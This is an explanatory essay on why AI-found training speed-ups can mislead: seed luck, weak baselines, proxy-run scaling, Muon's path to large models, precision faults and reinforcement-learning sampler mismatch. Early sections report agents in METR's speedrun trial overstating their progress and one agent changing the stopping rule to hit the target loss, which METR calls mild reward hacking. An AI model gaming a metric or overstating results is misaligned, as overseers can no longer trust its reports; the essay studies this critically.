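Two of the agents in METR's trial mistook lucky timings for progress, and lucky seeds can mislead an agent in the same way. If an agent tests 100 useless changes once each, and the final losses follow a normal distribution, the best result will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than average. On the speedrun, that is a loss improvement of 0.0035, equivalent to cutting 28 steps, or about 1.9% of the training time. The best agent in METR's trial achieved a real gain of about 1.5%, so an agent that found nothing useful could have reported a larger one.

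Trying more variants makes the illusion slightly bigger. The best of 650 useless variants, about as many as GPT-5.5 produced in that trial, would look 3.1 standard deviations better, and the best of 10,000 would look almost 3.9 better. Running each variant eight times instead of once shrinks the illusion by a factor of √8, but the best of 100 would still look 0.9 standard deviations better.

Significance tests don't solve this if the agent applies them to every variant. At a 1% false-positive rate, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 useless changes passes.

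The remedy is to separate the search from the final test. The agent can use any search method, but once it has picked a version, somebody runs that version again with seeds that played no part in the choice, and only the new runs count. If the version won by luck, its advantage will disappear. METR had told its agents to confirm promising solutions with eight runs, but they still overstated their progress. The separation also fails if an agent adjusts the code after a disappointing final test and tries again on the same seeds, because those seeds have then become part of the search.

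Selection can also happen within a single run. In METR's trial, Claude Opus 4.8 changed the program to keep training past the end of its schedule and stop at the first check where the loss reached the target of 3.28. If the loss fluctuates between checks, the first reading below the target will often be luck. METR estimates that this change gave a 0.55% speed-up, but the contest's maintainer would reject it as brittle, and METR regards it as a mild form of reward hacking. Fixing the number of steps in advance and measuring the loss only at the end prevents this selection.

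Fresh seeds can't help if the agent has adapted the program to the validation text. The speedrun always measures the loss on the same 10,485,760 tokens, so after thousands of trials an agent may have kept some changes because they happen to suit that text. The engineer should hold back another sample throughout the search and measure the winning program on it once. The agent's code shouldn't calculate this loss. In METR's set-up, the agent's model had to return its predictions, and a protected program calculated the loss from them.

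### Removing what didn't help

A search that only adds changes can accumulate some that do nothing or make the result worse. The clearest example is Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). The AI company ran two coding agents, one using GPT-5.5 and the other Claude Opus 4.7, on a variant of the speedrun in which contestants may change only the optimiser and related settings, such as the learning rate and initial weights. The winner is the program that reaches the target loss in the fewest steps, however long each step takes. Results must clear a statistical threshold, to stop contestants from winning with lucky seeds.

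Over two weeks the agents did about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 GPU-hours. Opus reduced the number of steps to 2,930, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. People intervened around 100 times, mostly to check on the agents, and both agents built on optimisers that human contestants had published. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

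Prime Intellect then had the winning programs pruned. In leave-one-out pruning, an agent removes one component at a time, retrains the model and leaves the component out if the result doesn't get worse. A thorough round on Opus's last program cut about 20 steps from the record, a third of Opus's 60-step lead over the human entry, because some of the removed components had been slowing training. Some of the gain may have come from retuning, because the agent could also adjust a few settings during this round.

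There are two likely reasons why harmful components got in. A component may have passed its original test by luck, or it may have helped at first and become harmful when the agent added something else that did the same job better. Prime Intellect found that the agents kept adding components, rarely tried removing any and poorly understood how the parts interact, which at least partly supports the second explanation. Pruning took only about 5% of all runs, a small share for what it achieved.

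Deciding which parts of a change to remove also takes repeated runs, because otherwise the choice will depend on noise. The Yale students nearly removed their new component from one layer of their model without testing the removal. Training had set the component to a low strength in that layer, so removing it seemed to simplify the program without making it worse. When they tested this, the program didn't improve, so they kept the component there.

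The agents also rejected ideas too early. They did not always tune the learning rate for a new optimiser before testing it. Prime Intellect suspects that they discarded some good ideas as a result, such as the optimiser SOAP in the first session. This seems right, since both agents' best programs in the last session used SOAP for part of the network.

Newer models have done better in the same contest. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs with 18 models, each lasting up to eight days. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which lists the best validated result for each model, Claude Fable 5 leads with 2,726 steps and Claude Opus 5 is next with 2,920. Validation guards against lucky training seeds, but each figure is the best of several attempts. A typical attempt would do worse, and a model with more attempts is more likely to rank high.

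### Was the old code well tuned?

An optimisation can pass every statistical test only because it was compared with a weak baseline. If the engineer has spent a week tuning the new optimiser and no time on the old one, the new code may perform better only because of the tuning. Running more seeds won't reveal the problem, because the tuning produces a real difference in performance.

A speedrun contributor reports, in a post copied on the site Backlist, that with better settings alone, Muon, the contest's reference optimiser, needed 3,250 steps instead of 3,325. This 75-step gain is larger than Opus 4.7's 60-step lead over the human record.

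Wen, Hall and colleagues published the most thorough study of the problem, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, in 2025. They asked why so many papers claimed that a new optimiser trained language models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW, the long-standard variant of Adam, while hardly any developer of large models had switched. Part of the answer was that several of those papers had taken AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. For a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimiser could therefore be twice as fast as the untuned AdamW but no faster than a tuned one.

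To make a fair comparison, Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten other optimisers equally carefully. They changed one setting at a time, kept the best value, and cycled through the settings until nothing improved. They did this separately for six combinations of model size and amount of data, with models of up to about half a billion weights. Full tuning would have taken too much compute for the largest models, with 1.2 billion weights, so they extrapolated the best settings from the smaller ones.

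The separate tuning mattered because even similar optimisers need different settings. The best value for weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero at each step, was about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for an optimiser called Lion. An experiment that used the same value for both would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

After tuning, no optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and SOAP, treat the weights of a layer as a matrix instead of adjusting each weight separately. Their advantage depended on the size of the model:

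- With 0.1 billion weights, they were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.
- With up to about 0.5 billion weights, they were about 1.3 times as fast.
- With 1.2 billion weights, they were only about 1.1 times as fast.

The last figure is the least certain, because imperfectly extrapolated settings could have held back some optimisers more than others. All these figures measure speed by the number of training tokens needed to reach a given loss. The matrix-based optimisers do more calculation per step, and Wen and colleagues put the extra time at under 10% in a good implementation. If the extra time were the full 10%, a 1.1× advantage in tokens would save no time. If it were 2%, the upper limit for Muon in Trendshift's copy of the speedrun page, training would still be about 1.08 times as fast.

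Wen and colleagues also warn against judging optimisers before the end of training. Most runs gradually lower the learning rate in their later stages, and the loss curves of two optimisers can cross several times as it falls, so the one that leads halfway through may finish behind. Agents are prone to this mistake because stopping early saves compute. Prime Intellect found that its GPT-5.5 agent sometimes ended runs before the learning rate had finished falling.

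Even with careful tuning, no single ranking of optimisers holds in every situation. Muon was the best optimiser in the study when models trained on relatively little data for their size, but SOAP and another matrix-based optimiser, Kron, overtook it when there was eight times as much. A separate 2025 study by Semenov and colleagues found that AdEMAMix and Mars, which are not matrix-based, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov's most carefully tuned experiments used at most 100,000 tokens per batch, while Wen's used at least 400,000. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, and AdEMAMix and Mars are good at averaging out that noise.

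The length of the run matters for the same reason. AdEMAMix, one of the optimisers the Yale students tried on the speedrun in 2026, didn't help. djdumpling's explanation is that it averages gradients over tens of thousands of steps, while the whole speedrun lasts fewer than 1,500.

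## Why do small training runs not settle what happens at full scale?

Engineers use small training runs, called proxy runs, to predict the results of large ones. Proxy runs are useful for rejecting bad changes and finding candidates for further testing. They are less reliable for predicting how much a change will help a much larger model, because the best settings, the size of the numbers inside the model and the accumulated rounding error all change with scale. A change that helps a small model may help a large one less, or make its training collapse.

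A full-scale training run can take tens of thousands of times as many operations as a small one. The *Leaderboard* page of nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source project for training small language models, lists a three-hour run from January 2026 that took about 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a large model of the same name that uses 32 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that is about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, nearly 70,000 times as many as the nanochat run.

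### Settings that depend on size

The best learning rate usually falls as a model gets wider. Each output of a layer is a sum over all the layer's inputs, and Adam changes each weight by about the learning rate at each step. If these updates all push an output in the same direction, doubling the number of inputs doubles the change in that output, so a learning rate that suits a narrow layer can be too high for a wide one.

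Maximal update parametrisation, or muP, is a set of rules that corrects for how the best learning rate changes with a model's width. For Adam, it scales a hidden layer's learning rate in inverse proportion to the layer's width. If 0.008 works best at a width of 256, muP predicts 0.001 at a width of 2,048, so an engineer can tune the narrow model and reuse the result. This reasoning concerns width, so it doesn't determine the best batch size or how the learning rate should change when the run gets longer.

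Another approach is to tune several small models and look for a trend. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, used these settings for AdamW at Moonshot AI, with each batch consisting of texts of about 8,000 tokens:

| Weights | Training tokens | Learning rate | Texts per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 8.9 billion | 0.00095 | 96 |
| 0.8 billion | 20.8 billion | 0.00088 | 160 |
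| 1.5 billion | 38.9 billion | 0.00083 | 256 |

The learning rate falls by only 13% while the model becomes almost four times as large. The researchers chose a peak learning rate of 0.00042 for the company's larger model, Moonlight, which is about half the value in the last row. Moonlight uses about 2.2 billion weights for each token, so extrapolating from size alone would have given a rate nearly twice as high. It also trained on about 150 times as many tokens, in much larger batches, and has a mixture-of-experts design that differs from that of the small models. Any of these differences could have changed the best learning rate.

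Karpathy found a similar problem with batch size. He had tuned nanochat's batches to about half a million tokens on a 12-layer model, but his 26-layer model worked better with a million. According to the nanochat repository, the larger batch, together with a 3% cut in training data, reduced the time needed to match GPT-2's score on a set of tests from 2.91 to 2.76 hours. An agent experimenting only on the 12-layer model would probably have rejected the larger batch. Karpathy then added a formula that calculates the batch size from a model's depth, so that other models would benefit too.

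These examples show that it is risky to judge an optimisation at one size with fixed settings. It may look bad on the large model only because the learning rate is wrong for that size, or look good on the small one only because the batch size happens to suit it. Proxy runs at several sizes can show whether the best setting rises or falls as the model grows, but they can't guarantee that the trend continues at full scale.

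### Extending a curve

The same method can predict the loss itself. Engineers train models with increasing amounts of compute, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the full-scale run. A common formula for this curve, called a scaling law, is

loss = *E* + *a* × *C*<sup>−*b*</sup>

*E* is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute the engineer uses, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *C* is the compute, and *a* × *C*<sup>−*b*</sup> is the reducible loss, which falls faster when *b* is larger. If *b* is 0.050, ten times as much compute lowers the reducible loss by about 11%.

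Suppose a new training recipe has a reducible loss 3% lower than the old one's in a proxy run, but its exponent is 0.045 instead of 0.050. With *k* times as much compute, the ratio of the new reducible loss to the old is

0.97 × *k*<sup>0.005</sup>

The curves cross where this equals 1, at *k* = (1 ÷ 0.97)<sup>200</sup>, or about 440. The last column of the table converts the difference in loss into the compute the old recipe would need to match the new one.

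| Compute, relative to the proxy run | New reducible loss against old | Compute the old recipe needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.0% lower | 1.84× |
| 10× | 1.9% lower | 1.46× |
| 100× | 0.7% lower | 1.16× |
| 440× | equal | 1.00× |
| 1,000× | 0.4% higher | 0.92× |
| 10,000× | 1.6% higher | 0.73× |

In the proxy run, the new recipe improves results as much as 84% more compute would, but at 10,000 times the scale it wastes about a quarter of the compute. Running more seeds at the original size would not reveal this, because the new recipe really is better there.

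Runs at several sizes can reveal where the curves cross, but only if they measure the exponents precisely. The curves would cross at about 26,000 times the compute if the new exponent were 0.047, but at about 78 times if it were 0.043. An error of 0.002 in either direction can therefore change the engineer's decision about whether to adopt the recipe.

Errors in the measured losses grow as the curve extends further. Suppose the engineer trains both recipes at two sizes, one with ten times the compute of the other, and measures each reducible loss with a standard error of 0.2%. The gap between the recipes then has a standard error of about 0.28% at each size. Extending the line through the two gaps to 1,000 times the smaller run's compute gives

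predicted gap = 3 × (gap at the larger size) − 2 × (gap at the smaller size)

The standard error of this prediction is √(3² + 2²) × 0.28%, or about 1%. A real improvement of 0.5% would therefore be too small to detect, even though, with an exponent of 0.050, it is equivalent to about 10% of the compute. More sizes and seeds help only if a single straight line on logarithmic axes fits the whole range.

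Published exponents vary by much more than 0.005. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured 0.093 for small language models. They cite one earlier study that found values from 0.092 to 0.106, and another that used different data and a different tokeniser and found 0.154. Testing two recipes side by side on the same data removes many of these differences, so a direct comparison is more precise than this spread suggests.

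A well-known extrapolation from small runs went wrong in 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues used them to decide how to divide a growing compute budget between a larger model and more training data, and gave too little to data. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that attributes the error to the small model sizes, an incomplete count of the weights, and a warm-up period (the initial steps in which the learning rate rises) that was the same length for every model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of data should grow at the same rate, a result known as the Chinchilla scaling law. The two rules are about equally efficient in the range that Kaplan's team tested and diverge only above it, so more tests at the original scale would not have revealed the mistake.

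### Muon, from a speedrun to a trillion weights

The optimiser Muon is the best-documented case of a speedrun idea moving to large models. METR traces it from the third record of the NanoGPT speedrun to Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Engineers kept the central idea but had to change how they applied it.

For each matrix of weights, Muon keeps a running average of recent gradients and then orthogonalises it. Any matrix is a combination of separate directions, each with its own strength. If three directions have strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1, an ordinary update moves the weights 100 times as far in the strongest direction as in the weakest. Orthogonalising sets all the strengths to about 1, so a few directions don't dominate learning. Exact orthogonalisation is slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication.

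Liu and colleagues found that Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank when they trained larger models on more tokens. Some weights and layer outputs kept growing until the model's 16-bit number format was too coarse to store them accurately. The original Muon had no weight decay to limit this growth, so the researchers added it. They compared the two versions by training a model with 800 million weights on 100 billion tokens, about five times the amount of data that makes best use of the compute. Muon without weight decay learned faster at first, so a test that stopped early would have picked it, but the version with weight decay reached a lower loss and also beat AdamW.

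The size of the updates also needed correcting. An orthogonalised matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns has as many directions as the smaller of *m* and *n*, each with a strength of 1. The squares of its entries therefore add up to that smaller number. Dividing by the number of entries, *m* × *n*, and taking the square root gives the typical size of an entry:

typical update = 1 ÷ √(the larger of *m* and *n*)

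Muon's update to a square weight matrix, before the learning rate scales it, has a root-mean-square size of 0.026 at width 1,536, the width of Liu and colleagues' smallest model, and 0.012 at Kimi K2's width of 7,168. With the same learning rate, Muon would therefore move the larger model's weights less than half as far.

The researchers multiplied each update by 0.2 × √(the larger of *m* and *n*), which gives every matrix a typical update of 0.2, close to AdamW's. In an early-stage test on models of about 800 million weights, validation loss was 2.789 when they adjusted for each matrix's shape and 2.812 when they used a single correction for all matrices. This adjustment also let them reuse the learning rate and weight decay they had tuned for AdamW. According to *MeqMuon* (2026), later models have kept the correction, with the same factor of 0.2 in Kimi K2 and 0.18 in DeepSeek-V4.

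Muon also needed new code to divide the work among processors. A common memory-saving method gives each processor a slice of the optimiser's data. This suits AdamW, which updates each weight separately, but Muon needs the whole matrix, so the processors first have to collect the slices. Liu and colleagues calculate that this adds at most 25% to the communication, and usually much less, and they saw no noticeable delay. A proxy run on a single machine can't measure this delay reliably, because processors within a machine exchange data over much faster connections than those between machines.

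With these changes, Muon did well against a tuned AdamW in models of 0.4 to 1.5 billion weights. It needed only about 52% as much compute to reach the same loss. The fitted curves were

Muon: 2.506 × *C*<sup>−0.052</sup>

AdamW: 2.608 × *C*<sup>−0.054</sup>

AdamW has the larger exponent, so Muon's advantage should shrink with scale. The formulas give realistic losses if *C* is in petaflop/s-days, a unit of 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. Extended to the scale of Kimi K2, they imply that Muon would need about 69% as much compute as AdamW. But the published exponents are rounded to three decimal places, and that rounding alone means the figure could be between 57% and 85%. Kimi K2 also has a different architecture from the models used to fit the curves, so even this range is too narrow.

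Wen and colleagues' comparison of optimisers is much less favourable to Muon, putting its advantage at only about 1.1× for a model with 1.2 billion weights. Both teams tuned AdamW, so a poorly tuned baseline doesn't obviously explain the difference. Batch size may explain part of it, because Moonshot used batches of 0.8 to 2 million tokens and Muon tends to cope better than AdamW with large batches. METR gives Muon as an example of an idea whose benefit may grow with scale, but both studies suggest that the benefit shrinks.

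Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights in total, provides more direct evidence. Liu and colleagues trained one copy with Muon and another with AdamW, and compared them after 1.2 trillion tokens. The Muon model scored higher on a programming test (37.2 against 29.3) and a mathematics test (19.8 against 16.1). The two were almost level on a general knowledge test (60.4 against 60.2), and the Muon model scored lower on a reasoning test (43.2 against 45.3). This is one run of each, stopped before the learning rate had finished falling, but it is good evidence that Muon still helped at this size.

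Pretraining loss also doesn't show how the choice of optimiser affects later stages of training. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, another company's finished model, it scored 85.8 on a set of school mathematics problems with Muon and 89.8 with Adam. More generally, they found that Muon has little advantage in fine-tuning if the model was pretrained with a different optimiser. A company that switches optimisers for speed may therefore have to change its fine-tuning too.

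### Attention scores that keep growing

Moonshot met another problem when it scaled Muon further. In an attention layer, each token has a query, which represents the kind of information relevant to it, and a key, which represents the information it contains. The layer multiplies queries by keys to get a score for each pair of tokens, and softmax turns the scores into proportions. Each layer does this in several parallel units called heads.

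Attention scores can grow quickly because they depend on two sets of weights. If the queries and keys both grow by 10%, the scores grow by 21%. Once one score is far above the rest, softmax gives almost all the attention to a single token, and small changes in the other scores have almost no effect. Large scores are also harder to represent accurately. In BF16, numbers just below 1,000 are 4 apart, and a difference of 4 between two scores changes the ratio of attention between their tokens by a factor of about 55.

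According to *Kimi K2*, the highest attention scores quickly passed 1,000 when Moonshot trained a 53-billion-weight model using Muon. Scores that large usually make training unstable, with sudden jumps in the loss, and sometimes the model stops learning. The company saw this more often with Muon than with AdamW.

Its remedy, QK-Clip, checks each head after an update. If the highest score is above 100, it multiplies the query and key weights by

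√(100 ÷ highest score)

If the highest score is 400, the factor is 0.5. Halving both the queries and the keys divides the scores by four, which brings the highest one back to 100. Only a few heads had exploding scores, so the company corrects those heads individually and leaves the others alone.

Kimi K2, with just over a trillion weights, then trained without any jumps in the loss. Its highest scores rose to the limit of 100 early on and fell to a stable range only after about 30% of the run. Neither the original speedrun nor the comparison on models of up to 1.5 billion weights had led Moonshot to add this protection. The company saw that it was necessary only after a mid-sized run, with about a twentieth as many weights as the final model.

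QK-Clip is one of several remedies. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained with QK-Clip, checked every 10 steps, with a limit of 100 in the main run and 200 in a later stage with very long texts. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes attention scores that kept growing under Muon in a set-up copied from the 7-billion-weight model OLMo 3. That set-up already normalised the queries and keys, but across a whole layer, so a few heads could still grow at the expense of the rest. Normalising each head separately stopped the growth. A stable program's existing safeguards may therefore stop working when an engineer replaces its optimiser.

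Small models can reveal some instabilities if engineers train them at higher learning rates than usual. In *Musec* (2026), which proposes another way of limiting Muon's updates, a small NanoGPT model failed to learn at the highest learning rate tested, with either Muon or Muon plus QK-Clip. The new method still worked at that rate, although with looser limits the loss jumped late in training. Such tests take little compute and can show which of two recipes is more fragile, but not when a large model will become unstable at its normal learning rate. QK-Clip limits attention scores and had worked on Kimi K2, so its failure on the small model also shows that attention scores are not the only possible cause of instability.

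### Rounding errors and other slow faults

Rounding errors from reduced precision can build up over a long run, and how much they do depends mostly on whether they cancel. Suppose rounding shifts a weight by a millionth at every step. If the direction is random, the typical drift after 350,000 steps is about √350,000 millionths, or 0.0006. If the direction is always the same, the drift is 0.35, though later updates may correct some of it. After 1,400 steps, the length of a speedrun, the one-directional drift would be only 0.0014, which may be too small to notice.

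According to *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026), Qiu and Yao traced a training failure with FlashAttention to this kind of bias. The rounding errors were biased in one direction, and they combined with similar patterns in the model's internal representations to corrupt the weight updates. A proxy run can help find such a bias if the engineer compares the low-precision gradients with accurate ones and checks whether the errors average out to zero. It is less useful for predicting when the bias will do visible damage.

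Longer sums can also make each step less accurate. DeepSeek's 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3 describes this problem in 8-bit matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's H800 GPUs, which kept too few digits while adding up the products. The relative error reached nearly 2% for sums of 4,096 terms. Wider models have longer sums, so a test on a narrow model would underestimate the error. To reduce it, DeepSeek moved the partial sums into 32-bit arithmetic at regular intervals.

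The company tested its 8-bit method on two models before using it at full scale. One had about 16 billion weights and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had about 230 billion weights and trained on 0.9 trillion. In both cases the loss stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's. A different way of rounding the gradients made a 16-billion-weight model diverge in a run of about 300 billion tokens, so these tests could reveal serious faults.

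DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as either test model. Its success shows that 8-bit training can work at that scale, but without a copy trained in 16-bit arithmetic, nobody can measure how much the lower precision hurt the result. Even a 0.25% difference may matter, because making up for it would take about 5% more compute, based on the exponent in Liu and colleagues' AdamW formula. DeepSeek considered the difference to be within the normal variation of training, and 8-bit arithmetic can save much more than 5% of the time, so using it still looks sensible.

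On small models, the gain from 8-bit training can be modest. When Karpathy switched most of nanochat's layers to 8 bits, the time to match GPT-2 fell from 3.04 to 2.91 hours. According to the nanochat project, each step became slightly less effective but much faster. Karpathy also increased the depth from 24 to 26 layers and trained on less data per weight, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of switching to 8 bits.

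Training with 4 bits leaves less room for error. In 2025, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens with its NVFP4 format, keeping some sensitive layers at higher precision. For most of the run, the loss was less than 1% above that of an 8-bit version, but the gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% when the learning rate fell towards the end. A test that stopped before then would have underestimated the final gap.

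NVIDIA found that the two models performed similarly on most benchmarks, which is a reason to accept the higher loss. But by the same AdamW formula, closing a 1.5% gap would take roughly a third more compute, so 4-bit training would have to be about a third faster to reach the same loss in the same time. This estimate is rough because the exponent comes from other models and data.

Larger sizes can also expose faults in code meant to preserve behaviour. Many kernels index arrays with a signed 32-bit integer, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. Suppose a kernel processes 50,000 scores for each token in a batch, one for every word in the vocabulary. With 16,384 tokens, the array has about 820 million entries and the kernel works. With 65,536 tokens, it has about 3.3 billion, and the kernel can read or write the wrong memory. A proxy run with small batches won't reveal this, but the engineer can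 find it with a single call on the full-sized array, without a long run.

### Which small-scale gains survive?

Karpathy's experiment with an AI agent, a set-up he calls autoresearch, is the clearest example of improvements transferring from a small model to a larger one. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent worked on a small language model for two days, ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. The agent made its changes on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then applied them to a 24-layer model.

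On the larger model, the time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or about 11%. Karpathy writes in nanochat that the changes "easily translated". He repeated the new run five times, and the average test score was well above the target. The new run used about 8% less training data, so most of the gain came from learning more from each token, and that kind of gain might not have transferred.

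This did test transfer, but only over a limited range of model sizes. nanochat makes deeper models wider too, so doubling the depth gives about eight times as many weights in the layers. If data grows in proportion, the larger model needs about 64 times as much compute. That is enough to expose a setting that suits only the smallest models. In the worked example above, however, the new recipe would still be ahead at 64 times the compute and would fall behind only at 440 times. Karpathy said that the work is "a lot more complex at scale", although he expects the method to succeed there.

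Gundlach and colleagues measured how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older one, and whether that saving grows with scale. They found that some savings grow and others do not. The saving grew when the transformer, the design behind current language models, replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The transformer needed about an eighth as much compute to reach an easy loss target, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a harder one.

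Most smaller improvements, by contrast, saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested. These included newer ways of normalising values and encoding word order, and using Adam instead of SGD, a simpler optimiser. This is encouraging for AI-written optimisations, since agents mostly make changes of this kind. But the finding doesn't cover every optimiser, and Muon's smaller exponent in Moonshot's experiments suggests that its advantage shrinks with scale.

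The study's largest claims depend on a long extrapolation. The researchers estimate that improvements since 2012 made training 3,360 times more efficient at 2023 compute levels. They attribute 88% of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, both of which help more in larger training runs. But the transformers they trained had between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, so small errors in the scaling exponents could greatly change the estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted curves to the results of many published models, found that changes in the exponents had contributed little. The study's experiments compare methods more directly but cover a much smaller range of model sizes.

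If some methods do help more at larger scales, relying on proxy runs will also mean rejecting good ideas. An optimisation might save nothing on a small model, or even slow its training, and still help a large one. An agent that keeps only what works on the small model would discard it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version in which the available compute limits how far better algorithms can increase capability. In that case, automating the search for algorithms brings limited progress until developers can afford larger runs.

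Anthropic has reported that a result its agents achieved on small models "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models". The agents were studying how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers, while two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. Gains that agents make by optimising a score on small models may therefore not hold at full scale. The work wasn't about training speed, so it doesn't show how often faster training code fails to transfer.

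Karpathy proposes that large companies have agents tune small models and then promote the best ideas to larger and larger ones. This is the most practical answer to the problems of scale, because each step up tests the trend again, but the compute required limits how close to full scale the tests can get. Running one version at a ten-thousandth, a thousandth and a hundredth of the full compute takes about 1.1% of the full budget, and running both the old and new versions takes 2.2%. Also running both versions at a tenth of the full compute raises the total to about 22%.

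By comparison, the best agent in METR's speedrun trial found an improvement of 1.5%. Even the set of tests that needs less compute would use more than that improvement saves on a single full-scale run, before counting repeats with other seeds. Testing many changes together, as Karpathy did with his 20, spreads the compute across them. But the gains from separate tests don't simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested individually, they expected a 21.7× saving in compute and measured 7.9×.

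## How can faster text generation disturb reinforcement learning?

After pretraining a language model to predict existing text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own answers. To save time, they use one program to generate the answers and another to update the weights. The two programs round differently even when they hold the same weights, so the model in effect learns from text that a slightly different model generated. In some experiments, this difference alone made training collapse. A faster kernel that changes only the rounding may therefore be harmless in pretraining but alter reinforcement learning.

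### Two programs with the same weights

A simple version of one training step has four parts:

1. The model writes several answers to each question in a batch.
2. A grader scores the answers. For mathematics, it can be a short program that compares the final number with the known solution.
3. The code subtracts the average score for that question from each answer's score. The result is the answer's advantage.
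4. The weights move so that tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more probable, and tokens in answers with a negative advantage become less probable.

If two of eight answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average score is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25.

Writing answers is slow because the model must finish each token before starting the next. The weight update can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once, but it needs a backward pass. Developers therefore generate the answers with a specialised inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, and update the weights with training software, such as PyTorch's FSDP or NVIDIA's Megatron. Researchers call the first program the sampler and the second the trainer. After an update, the sampler receives the new weights.

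### One question, 80 different answers

Even a single sampler can give different answers to the same request. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times to write about the physicist Richard Feynman. Although the model always chose the most probable token instead of picking at random, it produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

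The cause was the batch size. An inference engine processes many requests together, and its kernels split their sums differently for large and small batches. The same batch always gives the same result, but the batch size depends on how many other requests arrive at that moment.

The lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers became identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, vLLM took 26 seconds with its usual kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after the lab improved the attention kernel. The lab had not put much effort into optimising these kernels, so the remaining slowdown of about 60% could probably be reduced.

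### From one token to a whole answer

For each token, the size of the disagreement is the ratio

trainer's probability ÷ sampler's probability

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the ratio for the answer is the product of the tokens' ratios. If the ratio is 1.001 at each of 1,000 tokens, the product is 1.001<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 2.7. Over 10,000 tokens, the product is about 22,000. But if half of the 1,000 ratios are 1.001 and the other half are 0.999, the product is almost exactly 1.

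Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured the disagreement between sampler and trainer on about 20 million tokens of answers to mathematics problems. They estimated the KL divergence, which here is the average logarithm of the ratio of the sampler's probability to the trainer's. It was 0.00064 per token for Qwen3-8B, a dense model (one without separate experts), and 0.001535 for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights. Over 1,000 tokens these add up to 0.64 and 1.535, so a typical answer of that length would be about 1.9 times as probable under the sampler as under the trainer for the dense model, and about 4.6 times as probable for the mixture-of-experts model.

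Disagreements on single tokens can be much larger than the average. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) published one of the first accounts of the problem in August of that year. They found tokens to which vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP a probability of 0, with the same weights in both.

### How a small bias enters the update

Suppose the next token can only be "yes" or "no". The trainer gives each a probability of 0.5, while the sampler gives "yes" 0.51 and "no" 0.49. Both tokens lead to equally good answers, each with an advantage of 1, so training should not favour either.

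Each time the sampler writes "yes" or "no", the update pushes the model towards that token. 100 samples produce on average 51 pushes towards "yes" and 49 towards "no", so "yes" becomes slightly more probable. If the samples had come from the trainer's own probabilities, the pushes would have cancelled. If the sampler still favours "yes" after it receives the new weights, the next step makes "yes" more probable again.

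*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) calls this leftover push the drift, following earlier work by Marek and Ryabinin. The drift pulls the trainer's token probabilities towards the sampler's when the model is heading for a good answer, and pushes them away after a mistake.

The standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies each token's contribution by its probability ratio. The 51 pushes then count as 51 × 0.5 ÷ 0.51 = 50, the other 49 also count as 50, and the drift disappears.

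Thinking Machines Lab tested this by training a model with about 8 billion weights on mathematics problems. Without a correction, the score collapsed partway through training, and the loss jumped around step 318. Importance weighting prevented the collapse. Making the sampler's and trainer's probabilities match bit for bit also prevented it, without any weighting.

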